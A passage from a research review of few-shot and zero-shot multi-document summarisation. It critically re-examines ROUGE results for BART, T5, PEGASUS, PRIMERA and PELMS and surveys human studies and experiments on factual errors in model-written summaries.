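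Even on TAC 2009 and MEDIQA, the absence of a significant difference does not show that the models are equally good. On TAC 2009 BART scored 0.92 points more than T5. The margins of error, which are half the width of each interval, are about 1.18 for BART and 1.47 for T5. Treating the two errors as independent, the margin for the difference between the models is:

√(1.18² + 1.47²) ≈ 1.9

The true difference could therefore plausibly be anywhere from a 1.0-point lead for T5 to a 2.8-point lead for BART. A 2.8-point lead would be large for this research, and a test on 30 topics could easily miss it. On DUC 2007, the same calculation puts BART ahead of T5 by 2.8 to 6.2 points. Comparing the models topic by topic would be more sensitive, because some topics are hard for every model and that variation widens all the intervals, but Goodwin and colleagues published only the separate intervals.

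*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* is a wider study of this problem.

The paper (2020) presents evidence that underpowered experiments, which are too small to detect the differences being tested, are widespread in language research. It also warns that a significant improvement found in a small test is likely to be exaggerated or even in the wrong direction. BART's lead on DUC 2007 may therefore be smaller than it looks. The intervals also reflect only the variation between test topics. Goodwin and colleagues report a single set of ten training topics per dataset, and a different ten might have changed the order of the models.

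BART was also the largest of the three models. Goodwin and colleagues aimed for versions with similar numbers of parameters, but the BART-Large they used has about 400 million, while T5-Base and PEGASUS-Base have about 220 million each. All three have 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers, but BART's layers are wider. BART's lead may be due as much to its size as to how Lewis and colleagues pretrained it.

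The choice of input raises a bigger problem. The models again read only 512 tokens, and a DUC 2007 cluster contains 25 articles. If these are about as long as the DUC 2004 articles, which average 588 words, the models read less than 3 per cent of each cluster. Their summaries depended heavily on which articles came first. Goodwin and colleagues sorted the articles by their similarity to the human-written reference summary, so the reference helped determine what the models read, even in the zero-shot tests. In practice, someone who needs a new summary has no reference to sort by, so the scores are probably higher than the models would achieve in use. The sorting may not have affected the models' ranking much, because it was the same for all three.

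Some of the zero-shot scores seem to reflect length more than quality. BART scored 12.82 on TAC 2009 and 28.97 on TAC 2010, although both call for summaries of about 100 words from ten newswire articles. Its repetition rate, which measures how often a summary reuses its own words, was 7 per cent on TAC 2009 and 28 per cent on TAC 2010. A very short text has little chance to repeat itself, so BART probably wrote very little on TAC 2009. After ten examples it had the highest score on that dataset. The examples may have taught it how much to write, since ten are unlikely to have taught it much about summarising news.

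The ranking of the models also depends on the version of ROUGE. With ten examples on DUC 2007, PEGASUS had the lowest ROUGE-1 score but the highest ROUGE-L score (18.88), and its ROUGE-L interval was entirely above T5's. Its repetition rate was 74 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for each of the other two models.

### PRIMERA and the length of the output

Xiao and colleagues compared PRIMERA with PEGASUS, BART and LED, the Longformer encoder-decoder that PRIMERA starts from. In the main zero-shot test, they limited each model's output to the average length of the dataset's reference summaries. PRIMERA scored 42.0 on ROUGE-1 on Multi-News, against 32.0 for PEGASUS and 17.3 for LED. On Multi-XScience, its lead over PEGASUS was much smaller, 29.1 to 27.6. On WCEP-10, PEGASUS scored higher than PRIMERA's 28.0.

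The length limit has a large effect on these scores. An appendix to the PRIMERA paper contains a second set of zero-shot results, apparently from runs without the limits, in which PRIMERA scores only 13.5 on WCEP-10. References there average 28 words, and a 200-word output that included every word of a 28-word reference would score only 24.6 on ROUGE-1 (2 × 28 ÷ 228). PRIMERA tends to write long summaries because its pretraining targets contain about 30 per cent of a cluster's sentences, or some 500 words for an average cluster. Xiao and colleagues argue, reasonably, that users normally know roughly how long a summary should be. But the limit still gives the model information about the test dataset, so scores with and without it are not comparable.

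In the few-shot tests, Xiao and colleagues used the same five sets of training examples for every model and averaged the results. They kept the validation sets as small as the training sets, so a "10-example" result used 20 reference summaries. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores from the appendix.

| Dataset | Examples | PEGASUS | BART | LED | PRIMERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-News | 0 | 31.97 | 26.10 | 16.60 | 39.09 |
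| | 10 | 39.02 | 42.30 | 38.86 | 44.02 |
| | 100 | 42.99 | 44.23 | 44.45 | 46.01 |
| WCEP-10 | 0 | 27.69 | 7.11 | 5.69 | 13.50 |
| | 10 | 35.60 | 37.46 | 36.29 | 38.97 |
| | 100 | 42.09 | 41.34 | 41.83 | 42.96 |
| Multi-XScience | 0 | 27.33 | 15.21 | 11.79 | 26.90 |
| | 10 | 28.14 | 27.80 | 26.57 | 28.36 |
| | 100 | 28.01 | 31.17 | 29.46 | 31.25 |

Ten training examples raised PRIMERA's score on WCEP-10 from 13.5 to 39.0 and put it ahead of PEGASUS. The length limit alone had raised it to 28.0, so more than half of the gain may have come from shorter summaries. BART's rise from 7.1 to 37.5 probably has the same explanation.

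Xiao and colleagues claim that PRIMERA improves ROUGE-1 by up to 5 points with as few as ten training examples. On Multi-News, it does lead PEGASUS by 5 points, but it leads BART, the best of the other models, by only 1.7. On Multi-XScience, it leads PEGASUS by 0.2 points, and PEGASUS has a slightly higher ROUGE-L. Differences that small could easily come from the choice of training examples.

The comparison with LED is better evidence for PRIMERA's pretraining, because the two models share an architecture and a limit of 4,096 input tokens. On Multi-News, PRIMERA leads by 5.2 points with ten examples and by 1.6 with 100. PRIMERA also has separator tokens between documents, which LED lacks, so the pretraining may not account for the whole lead. Longer inputs did not help BART or PEGASUS, which lack PRIMERA's pretraining. When Xiao and colleagues raised BART's limit from 1,024 tokens to 4,096,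 its ten-example score fell from 42.3 to 37.9. PEGASUS fell from 39.0 at 512 tokens to 34.9 at 4,096.

PRIMERA's zero-shot lead over PEGASUS on Multi-News is either 5.5 or 10 points, depending on whose PEGASUS score one uses. Zhang and colleagues published 36.5, while Xiao and colleagues got 32.0 when they ran the model themselves. At 10 and 100 training examples, Xiao and colleagues found that their scores closely matched the published ones, and they attribute the small differences to sampling. Sampling cannot explain the zero-shot gap, because a zero-shot test has no training examples to sample. The two teams may have used different output settings, shortened the clusters differently, or used different versions of PEGASUS. Xiao and colleagues describe theirs as pretrained on both C4 and HugeNews, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the HugeNews version for their low-resource tests.

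Later readers have sometimes overlooked that a score is zero-shot. Thevapalan and de Silva, in *A Comparative Study of Multi-document Summarization Techniques*, list PRIMERA's 42.0 on Multi-News beside 46.05 and 50.64 for two models that use graphs of the source text, and conclude that such models generally outperform plain transformers. The 42.0 is PRIMERA's zero-shot score, while the other two models had been trained on the dataset. After full training, PRIMERA scored 49.9, well above the lower of the two graph-model scores and close to the higher.

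### PELMS

Peper and colleagues ran a broader comparison on six datasets: Multi-News, Multi-XScience, DUC 2004, Amazon product reviews, Yelp business reviews, and MetaTomatoes, a new collection of film reviews. Their few-shot results are averages of five runs. The table gives ROUGE-1 averaged over the six datasets. Pegasus-X is a version of PEGASUS for long inputs.

| Model | Zero-shot | 16 examples | 64 examples | Full training set |
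|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus-X | 30.4 | 31.9 | 35.4 | 36.6 |
| PRIMERA | 32.0 | 34.5 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| Centrum | 32.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| PELMS | 33.8 | 36.0 | 36.2 | 37.6 |

PELMS has the highest average at every size, but its lead over PRIMERA shrinks from 1.5 points with 16 examples to 0.4 with 64. PELMS does not lead on every dataset. In the zero-shot tests, Centrum, which is trained to write whole articles, scored 44.2 on Multi-News against 41.7 for PELMS, and 34.7 on DUC 2004 against 34.0. Centrum's 44.2 is slightly higher than PEGASUS's score with 1,000 examples in Zhang and colleagues' test, although PEGASUS's input covered far less of each cluster.

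PELMS did best on reviews. On Yelp it scored 31.7 zero-shot, while PRIMERA and Centrum each scored 27.4. Its pretraining text included more than a million clusters of Amazon and Yelp reviews, although Peper and colleagues removed documents that appear in the test sets. To separate the effects of text and method, they pretrained another model on the same text with PRIMERA's method. They compared the models by the geometric mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, averaged over the six datasets. PRIMERA scored 15.0 with its original pretraining text and 15.4 with PELMS's, while PELMS scored 16.7, so most of the improvement came from the method.

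Peper and colleagues also set a maximum output length for each dataset, from 96 tokens for the Amazon and Yelp reviews to 256 for Multi-News. In another zero-shot experiment, they gave PELMS a prefix that requested a shorter or longer summary, and reported the prefix with the highest ROUGE score for each dataset. This raised the average from 16.7 to 17.3. Choosing a prefix by its score requires reference summaries, which a true zero-shot user would not have. Such a user would not always have chosen the same prefix by common sense either, since the best one was "medium-long" for Amazon and "short-medium" for Yelp, although the reference summaries in both average just over 50 words.

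When a cluster has several reference summaries, Peper and colleagues count each one as a separate example. DUC 2004 has up to four per cluster, so 16 examples could come from as few as four clusters.

Two large language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, averaged 34.6 and 35.2 on ROUGE-1. PELMS, which has only 464 million parameters, scored higher than both when given 16 examples. But PELMS could learn the length and style of the reference summaries from those examples, while the language models had only a one-line instruction to write a multi-document summary. On average, 52 per cent of GPT-4's words and short word sequences did not appear in the source, against 30 per cent for PELMS with 16 examples. New wording tends to lower ROUGE even when the content is right, so these scores do not show that PELMS summarises as well as GPT-4.

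*Can one size fit all?* (2025) also prompts a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with zero or one example. A prompted model's output can vary by chance, depending on which examples are chosen and on randomness in generating the text. *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (2026) measures the variation from generation by having a model summarise the same document repeatedly with an identical prompt and comparing the results.

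### How many documents a summary draws on

PEGASUS did well on Multi-News even when given only about 400 words of each cluster. One reason may be that a single article often contains most of the reference summary's content. In *How "Multi" is Multi-Document Summarization?*, Wolhandler, Cattan and colleagues (2022) examined nine Multi-News clusters of four articles each. Human annotators had matched every statement in each reference summary with statements in the articles. On average, one article was enough to cover 70 per cent of the summary's statements, and two were enough to cover 95 per cent.

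To measure whole datasets, they automated the procedure. A program splits the reference summary and the articles into short statements, and a trained model matches them. The program then finds the article that covers the most statements, adds the article that contributes the most new ones, and continues until it has used the whole cluster. Statements that match nothing in any article do not count. On the scale of the published scores, the result is:

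Dispersion = 10 × Σ (1 − share covered by the best k articles), for k = 1 up to the number of articles

If one article covers everything, the dispersion is 0. If the best of three articles covers 85 per cent and the best two cover 97 per cent, the dispersion is 10 × (0.15 + 0.03 + 0) = 1.8, which is also the average for Multi-News. WCEP-10 averages 0.1, so a single article typically covers about 99 per cent of what the whole cluster covers. The averages are 5.4 for the TAC datasets and 16.5 for DUC 2006 and 2007. The matching model makes mistakes, and Wolhandler and colleagues could check the measure against human annotation only on the same nine clusters, but the differences between the datasets are large.

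Wolhandler and colleagues then fine-tuned PRIMERA on only the best article from each cluster and tested it in the same way. Its ROUGE-2 score on Multi-News was 19.5, compared with 19.4 when given every article. On WCEP-10 it scored 24.8 with the single article and 25.0 with all of them. The single article did clearly worse only on DUC, with 7.0 against 8.7. The researchers used the reference summary to identify the best article, which a working system could not do, and finding the right article is part of the task. Still, a model can score well on Multi-News or WCEP-10 without combining information from different articles.

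Average scores on Multi-News can also hide lower scores on larger clusters, because more than half of its training clusters contain only two articles. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) breaks the results down by cluster size and finds that ROUGE scores fall as the number of articles rises. A conventionally fine-tuned model had the best scores on clusters of two articles but did worse relative to the other models on larger ones.

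DUC 2007 is a better test of whether a model can combine documents, because its reference summaries draw on many articles. But in Goodwin and colleagues' experiment the models processed only 512 tokens of each cluster, so they had little chance to combine documents.

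## Factual errors found by human readers

After ten examples, BART, T5 and PEGASUS had nearly the same ROUGE scores on MEDIQA. Goodwin and colleagues print each model's answer to a question about the causes of childhood obesity, and BART's could mislead a parent. The source passage lists risk factors that people can change, such as unhealthy habits and surroundings, and others that they cannot, such as age, genetics, ethnicity and sex. BART's summary reverses this, listing age, genetics and sex as changeable and poor diet, inactivity, lack of sleep and stress as unchangeable.

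Swapping the two lists back would correct the summary without changing its ROUGE-1 score. The reference summary doesn't discuss which risks people can change, so nothing in it contradicts the error. Goodwin and colleagues report ROUGE, BLEU (another overlap score) and a repetition rate, but no measure of factual accuracy.

BART did not make this mistake before fine-tuning. Its zero-shot output needlessly repeats the question and then mostly copies sentences from the source. T5 with ten examples also copied the two key sentences almost word for word and got them right. The ten examples may have taught BART to reword its source, which made errors more likely, but one question is not enough to tell how often this happens.

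A demonstration that Google published with PEGASUS contains a similar error. A BBC article named four Royal Navy frigates for sale without stating how many there were, and PEGASUS's summary correctly said "four". To test whether this was luck, Zhang and colleagues added and removed names and ran the model again. It counted two, three and five ships correctly but gave six as "seven". The researchers describe this as a rudimentary ability to count.

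Changing a few names in the article also changed what the summaries reported about the sale, although that part of the article stayed the same. The five-ship summary says that nobody has submitted a bid. In the article, nobody had submitted a proposal to preserve the ships, but some bids had already been received and bidders were finalising theirs. A reader who checked only the number of ships would have accepted this summary. The six-ship summary says the frigates are about to go on sale, when the sale was already under way. The two-ship summary says they are "set to be sold as scrap", although the article said no decision was expected until the spring.

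### Counting errors in single-document summaries

To find out how common such errors are, Maynez and colleagues took 500 random articles from the XSum test set and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, four by models and one by the BBC journalist. For each of the 2,500 summaries, three trained annotators marked every span that the article did not support and classed it as intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one of the same words. The table gives percentages of summaries.

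| Writer | Intrinsic error | Extrinsic error | Either | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 27.3 |
| Convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 26.9 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 25.3 |
| Pretrained transformer (BERTS2S) | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 34.7 |
| BBC journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | – |

The journalists added unsupported material about as often as the models did, because XSum references often contain facts that the article leaves out, as with the stolen parrot. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true, but they asked three annotators to check the models' unfaithful summaries against Wikipedia and Google Search. Even for BERTS2S, only about one unfaithful summary in nine was judged true by all three.

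Annotation studies usually report agreement as kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Maynez and colleagues' annotators reached 0.67 to 0.73 when classing individual words as faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic, and 0.88 to 0.91 when judging whether a summary was true. Agreement was good, but the error rate still depends on how one combines the three annotators' judgements. If all three must mark the same word, about 1,530 of the models' 2,000 summaries (77 per cent) contain a hallucination. Yet Maynez and colleagues checked the truth of 1,869 summaries (93 per cent) because they contained a marked hallucination. The larger figure presumably includes summaries in which only one or two annotators had marked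 anything.

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) divides the errors models make into seven categories. It illustrates them with a text about the Ebola vaccine that the American regulator approved in 2019. According to that text, the approval came five years after the outbreak, and scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA before they could run trials.

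| Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The verb, or what links the participants | The regulator rejected the Ebola vaccine |
| Entity | Who or what took part | The regulator approved a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 |
| Circumstance | Time, place or manner | The approval came in 2014 |
| Coreference | A pronoun refers to the wrong thing or to nothing | "They say", with no people mentioned before |
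| Discourse link | The order or cause of events | Scientists run the trials, then sequence the DNA |
| Out of article | The source does not contain it | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to check | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started" |

Pagnoni and colleagues applied the scheme to 2,250 summaries of 500 articles, half from XSum and half from CNN/Daily Mail. Three crowd workers read each of the 4,942 sentences in context, decided whether it was factual (meaning faithful to the article) and, if not, chose one or more categories of error. The workers first passed a qualifying test, and the researchers kept testing them with artificial errors while they worked. Agreement between workers (kappa) was 0.58 on whether a sentence contained an error, but only 0.39 on the type of error, even for sentences that all three had rejected.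 The majority verdict agreed closely with an expert's on a sample of 201 items (kappa 0.86).

Readers judged by majority vote that 92 per cent of the models' XSum summaries contained an error, compared with 43 per cent for CNN/Daily Mail, where models copy more of the article. The most common types were out-of-article and entity errors on XSum, and entity and coreference errors on CNN/Daily Mail. BART, which the study tested only on CNN/Daily Mail, made errors in 27 per cent of its summaries. Pretraining had mostly reduced errors within single statements, so mistakes in pronouns and in the links between sentences made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

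Both studies evaluated BERTS2S on XSum, but FRANK reported an error rate of 83 per cent and Maynez and colleagues reported 73 per cent. The samples of articles may differ, and the studies also count errors differently. FRANK counts an error when two workers each find some error in a sentence, whereas Maynez and colleagues require three workers to mark the same word. It is therefore risky to compare error rates across papers, even when the model and dataset match.

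These studies used models that are now old. More recently, *An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models* (2025) had human evaluators look for four types of factual error in single-document summaries. GPT-4 made the fewest errors of every type. Across the models, the most frequent error was still including events that could not be inferred from the document, and further training to follow instructions sometimes seemed to make this worse.

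### Ratings of overall quality

PEGASUS did much better when people rated its summaries for general quality. Zhang and colleagues showed crowd workers an article with four summaries, without identifying the human one, and asked them to score each from 1 (poor) to 5 (great). They sampled 100 articles from each of XSum, CNN/Daily Mail and Reddit, and took the median of three ratings for every summary. After full fine-tuning, PEGASUS averaged 3.0 on XSum, the same as the journalists' reference summaries, and 3.6 on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 3.1 for the references. With 1,000 training examples, it scored 3.4 on XSum and 3.6 on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 3.2 for the references on both. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model had reached human-like performance on these two datasets.

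Nobody asked the workers to check each claim against the article, so they could give a high score to a clear, well-written sentence with the wrong price or town. The references are also a weak standard for faithfulness on XSum. In Maynez and colleagues' sample, 77 per cent of them contained something the article didn't support, so summaries could match the references in general quality and still contain many errors.

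With ten training examples, PEGASUS averaged 2.8 on XSum, against 3.2 for the journalists. Zhang and colleagues count this as not measurably worse because p was 0.1 and their threshold was p < 0.01, but a sample of about 80 articles per model could miss a real difference of 0.4 points. On Reddit, the ten-example model scored 2.6 against 3.3, a significant difference. All three datasets have only one source document per summary.

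### Summaries of several medical trials

The best evidence on multi-document summaries comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a model's conclusions with those of expert reviewers. The Cochrane Collaboration publishes systematic reviews, each of which gathers the trials on one clinical question and ends with a short statement of what they show. Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*, trained five versions of BART to write that statement from the trials' abstracts, about ten per review. They fully fine-tuned the models on 3,619 reviews.

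A doctor then rated the five versions' summaries for 100 reviews, 500 in all. Of each version's 100 summaries, 93 to 98 were strongly relevant and 88 to 97 were fluent, but only 34 to 54 were factual, which Wallace and colleagues define as agreeing moderately or strongly with the Cochrane authors' conclusions. The best version's input had tags marking the main findings, patients, treatments and outcomes. The five versions' ROUGE-L scores were within half a point of one another, so they barely reflected the difference the doctor saw.

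Even doctors found this hard to judge. Wallace and colleagues tried out three medically trained annotators on ten reviews and rejected two, who had given uniformly high scores even to summaries that flatly contradicted the reference. The third agreed reasonably well with an author of the paper, who is also a doctor (κ = 0.535). On ten further reviews, their agreement fell to 0.04, and the author's scores were on average 1.62 points higher on a five-point scale. They disagreed most often when the reference reported a lack of reliable evidence but hinted at a small benefit, because it was unclear how many points a summary should lose for mentioning only the lack of evidence. Both doctors ranked the five versions in broadly the same order, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

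Some of the low scores may be due to truncated input rather than fabrication. BART could take in only 1,024 tokens, while ten abstracts of average length come to about 2,450 words. A summary might disagree with the Cochrane review because the model never received the abstract of a key trial.

Shaib, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)*, compared GPT-3's zero-shot summaries of 100 single trials with its zero-shot summaries of the trials behind 50 Cochrane reviews. Three experts with medical training annotated all the single-trial summaries, and three others annotated all the multi-trial summaries. Agreement averaged 0.59. Most single-trial summaries were coherent and conveyed the key results. The mistakes were mostly minor, and omissions were more common than errors. The most common omission was the number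 of patients, which was missing in 41 cases.

For the reviews, the experts found that most of GPT-3's summaries followed from the material it had been given, but more than half of the summaries did not match the Cochrane authors' conclusions. GPT-3 reported that the treatment helped in most cases, while the Cochrane authors were more cautious. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the model summarises single trials well but has difficulty combining several.

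That conclusion needs some qualification, because the two tests used different standards. The single-trial summaries only had to match an abstract, and there were no expert-written summaries to compare them with. The reviews had to match the judgement of specialists who weigh the quality of each trial and discount exaggerated claims. When the experts checked whether the input supported the summary, GPT-3 did well on both. It lacked the critical judgement that a review requires, and without that judgement a summary can be faithful to the abstracts and still mislead doctors.

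The experts also never compared the reviews with the original abstracts. About 41 per cent of the inputs were too long for GPT-3, so Shaib and colleagues had it summarise each trial separately and then combine those summaries. The experts checked the final text against these intermediate summaries, so they could have missed errors introduced in the first step. In an appendix example, printed to illustrate copying, one abstract reports that the steroid betamethasone reduced variation in fetal heart rate by 19 per cent, body movements by 49 per cent and breathing movements by 85 per cent. GPT-3's final summary gives the same three figures for dexamethasone, a different steroid, and calls them a beneficial effect. If the drug's name changed in the first step, the experts would have seen dexamethasone in both texts.

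### Types of error in multi-document summaries

FRANK's categories describe a statement that is wrong about one article. With several documents, a model can also wrongly combine correct statements from different places. *Automatically Summarizing Evidence from Clinical Trials* (Ramprasad, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples from a prototype that retrieves up to five trials on a question and summarises them with models based on BART. A doctor on the team checked the output. One summary stated that there was no consensus on the best dose of the flu drug oseltamivir, though none of the trials raised that doubt. Another wrongly reported that chloroquine was effective against COVID-19.

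The table lists these with other multi-document cases. Two of the examples are constructed from the reports on the Colorado wildfires, in which the figure of nearly 1,400 evacuated homes covered only Summit County. The last column gives the closest category in FRANK.

| Error | Multi-document example | Closest FRANK category |
|---|---|---|
| Merged entities | One wildfire forces evacuations both around the San Juan forest and in Summit County (constructed) | Entity |
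| Wrong attribution | Betamethasone's results credited to dexamethasone (Shaib and colleagues) | Entity |
| Reversed relation | People can change their age and genes but not their diet (Goodwin and colleagues) | Entity |
| False consensus | Trials jointly show that chloroquine works against COVID-19 (Ramprasad and colleagues) | None |
| Wrong number | Nearly 1,400 homes evacuated in the whole of Colorado (constructed) | Circumstance or entity |
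| Invented detail | No agreement on the best dose of oseltamivir (Ramprasad and colleagues) | Out of article |

Some cases fit more than one row. The dexamethasone sentence may have come from confusing two drugs with similar names, which would make it a case of merged entities. The obesity error involves two neighbouring sentences in one passage, so a model could also make it when summarising a single document.

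False consensus is the error type that most clearly depends on having several documents. Ramprasad and colleagues don't print the chloroquine trials, so it is hard to tell whether the model ignored disagreement among them or misread them all. Shaib and colleagues' appendix shows one way this error can arise. A trial of inhaled steroids for asthma attacks introduced its conclusion that raising the dose was ineffective with the words "This study suggests". GPT-3's summary repeats the conclusion almost word for word but begins "The evidence suggests". The other trials may well have agreed, but the new wording presents one study's finding as the finding of all of them, and no single abstract contradicts it.

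### What readers miss in long clusters

A reader can confirm a claim by finding one passage that supports it, but must look through every document before rejecting it as unsupported. A reader who stops at the first supporting passage will miss any later article that corrects it, such as one with a revised death toll. A DUC 2007 cluster of 25 articles contains perhaps 14,700 words, which takes about an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Ramprasad and colleagues found that checking an ordinary BART summary of five trials meant reading the inputs in full. Shaib and colleagues' experts spent 10 to 15 minutes on each multi-document case. They needed 15 to 20 minutes for a single trial, for which they had two summaries to assess and more questions to answer.

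Annotators miss many errors even when there is only one source document. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked DeFacto, an existing set of human annotations. A language model proposed possible errors, and the researchers decided which were real. They found errors in 128 of the 500 summaries that the original annotators had marked as consistent, and the total number of recorded errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131.

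Readers may also judge a summary by its general impression. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, point out that most datasets record one human verdict per summary, and that a single unsupported sentence is meant to make the whole summary unfaithful. If each faithful sentence scores 1 and each unfaithful sentence scores 0, the verdict should equal the lowest score. A three-sentence summary with one error should therefore score 0, but a reader who goes by the average, 0.67, will pass it.

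Five language models judged every sentence in four datasets to test whether human verdicts on a summary follow the average of its sentence scores or the minimum. On two datasets, the human verdicts followed the average more closely whichever model did the judging. On the other two, this was true for three of the five models. Because the models make mistakes, a person also reread 78 sentences that all five had rejected in summaries that humans had passed. The reader confirmed 61 as unfaithful, although some were only scraps of website text. The share of passed summaries with at least one sentence rejected by all five models ranged from 2 to 40 per cent.

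The gap between the share of unfaithful sentences and the share of unfaithful summaries grows with summary length. If 5 per cent of sentences contain an error, and errors occur independently, then 5 per cent of one-sentence summaries are unfaithful, compared with 34 per cent of eight-sentence ones (1 − 0.95⁸). A reader who judges each summary by the average of its sentences would pass nearly all of them. Pagnoni and colleagues collected verdicts on single sentences because raters in a pilot study agreed less about whole summaries.

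People can also disagree when asked to mark the exact words that are wrong. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two annotators marked 176 and 154 errors in the same texts, but the marked passages overlapped with an F1 of only 0.20, or 0.34 on a more lenient measure. *FEQA* (2020) reports lower agreement on faithfulness for XSum than for CNN/Daily Mail, where summaries copy more of the source. This suggests that people find errors harder to spot when a model has reworded its source.

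Annotators can agree closely even when the source is very long. For *LongNovel* (2026), 16 specialists in Chinese language and literature annotated summaries of novels, and kappa was between 0.82 and 1.00 for every type of error. However, the dataset's rules favoured claims that were easy to cross-check and filtered out ambiguous ones, the kind that divided the doctors in Wallace and colleagues' study.

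Software can shorten the search. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) includes a prompt that requires a language model to cite at least one numbered source sentence as evidence against a sentence in the summary. The model will therefore cite evidence against correct sentences too, and a person has to decide which of it to accept. This is much quicker than reading 25 articles, but a reader who looks only at the cited sentences will miss any evidence the model didn't find.

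## Experiments on what causes the errors

To explain the errors rather than just count them, researchers have to change the training or the input and check whether the errors change too. They have tested six suspected causes this way, but seldom with several source documents, and they mostly relied on automatic metrics rather than human readers.

| Suspected cause | What researchers changed | Source documents | Strength of the evidence |
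|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported details in references | The references used in training | One and several | Experimental, the strongest of the six |
| Pretraining objective | Which sentences the model learns to write | One | Experimental, with little effect after fine-tuning |
| Weak synthesis | The order and balance of the inputs | Several | Experimental for the fault, speculative for its origin |
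| Position in the input | The order of the documents | Several, and papers cut into sections | Experimental but inconsistent |
| Position in the output | The length of the summary | One | Experimental for length, correlational for attention |
| Instruction tuning on summaries | The model, before and after training | One | Experimental, with few summaries |

### Unsupported details in the reference summaries

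If models learn to add unsupported details by imitating their references, training on cleaner references should reduce the errors.

Multi-News needs some cleaning, because a program collected its articles from the Internet Archive and sometimes saved the wrong text. For example, two of the three source texts for a summary about malaria are notices about how the archive collects web pages. Choi, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-News+*, had GPT-3.5 judge five times whether each article was relevant to its summary and took the majority verdict. This process rejected 27,052 of the 153,091 articles, or 18 per cent, and left 379 summaries with no relevant article. Human evaluators agreed with that result for 356 of the 379.

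Most of the rejected articles probably do little to teach the model to fabricate, because an irrelevant article doesn't make a reference summary unsupported if another article in the cluster supports it. The model has to invent the whole summary only when a cluster contains nothing relevant, and such clusters make up 0.7 per cent of the dataset. A failed download may also have removed the only source for some detail, but Choi and colleagues did not measure how often that happened.

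Training on the cleaned clusters raised BART's ROUGE-1 score from 48.6 to 49.2 and T5's from 40.1 to 40.5. These gains are small, and the test favoured the models trained on cleaned data, because both versions of each model summarised cleaned test clusters. Choi and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, so the experiment does not show whether cleaning reduces errors.

Hospital records give better evidence about summarising several documents. Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, used the discharge summary's account of a patient's stay as the reference and the notes written during the stay, 29 on average, as the source. They counted a reference sentence as supported if the notes contained all its medical terms and its meaning was close enough to that of the best-matching passages. Fifty-nine per cent of these sentences failed the test.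 One stated that staff had removed a chest tube "without complications", but the notes recorded only the removal.

The usual remedy is to discard bad references, which works best when there are few of them. An earlier filter, which looked for names and other entities missing from the source, kept 99 per cent of the CNN/Daily Mail examples and 66 per cent of XSum. The average hospital reference has more than 23 sentences, so nearly all of them probably contain something unsupported, and a strict filter would leave almost nothing to train on. Adams and colleagues therefore trained a model to rewrite the unsupported sentences. They corrupted supported sentences by deleting words and swapping in other drugs or diagnoses, then trained the model to restore the originals using the notes. In one case the model removed two cough medicines that were not in the notes, kept the mention of the cough,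 and added the patient's breathing support, which was in the notes.

Summarisers trained on the rewritten references were more faithful than those trained on the original or filtered ones, according to both automatic metrics and human evaluation. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024), which also describes the experiment, specifies the same 1,190 test cases for every model. However, rewriting adds supported details as well as removing unsupported ones, which also brings the references closer to the notes. Some of the gain may therefore come from the additions.

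Filtering has side effects that can look like greater faithfulness. *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (2023), which studied charts rather than documents, used an entailment model to remove unsupported sentences from the training summaries. Human readers then found significantly fewer hallucinations, but the new summaries were also shorter, and 28 per cent of them had only one sentence, which leaves less room for error. *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (2023) warns that dropping too many noisy examples makes a summariser copy more. *CaPE* (2021) adds that the discarded examples may contain useful knowledge of the task, so a filtered dataset is less varied as well as smaller.

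### The pretraining objective

If gap-sentence pretraining teaches a model to fabricate, choosing sentences that the visible text supports should help. Wan and Bansal tested this in *FactPEGASUS*. They give the example of a text about a fire in Seattle in which one sentence mentions a fire in Denver. PEGASUS's rule may choose that sentence because it shares many words with the others. Their rule adds a second score:

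Score(sentence) = ROUGE-1(sentence, rest of the document) + FactCC(sentence, rest of the document)

FactCC is a classifier that outputs 1 if the rest of the document supports the sentence and 0 otherwise. The Denver sentence gets 0, so a sentence about Seattle is chosen instead. Wan and Bansal also had the model write only one sentence per document, because each additional sentence could include something unsupported.

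They also made three changes to fine-tuning. The first corrects the references. One XSum reference reports that Mikel Arteta has taken a coaching job at Manchester City, but the article calls him only "Arteta", so the program deletes "Mikel". If the article contains no shorter form, the program deletes the whole name or number. Deleting alone would alter 75 per cent of XSum's training references. It also removes true information and can leave a sentence without a subject.

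The second change is contrastive training, which teaches the model to tell the reference from altered copies. A program replaces Arteta with another name, such as Manuel Pellegrini, who appears in the same article. The model turns the article D and each summary S into vectors, and training reduces this loss:

Loss = −log [exp(sim(D, S) ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(sim(D, S′) ÷ τ)]

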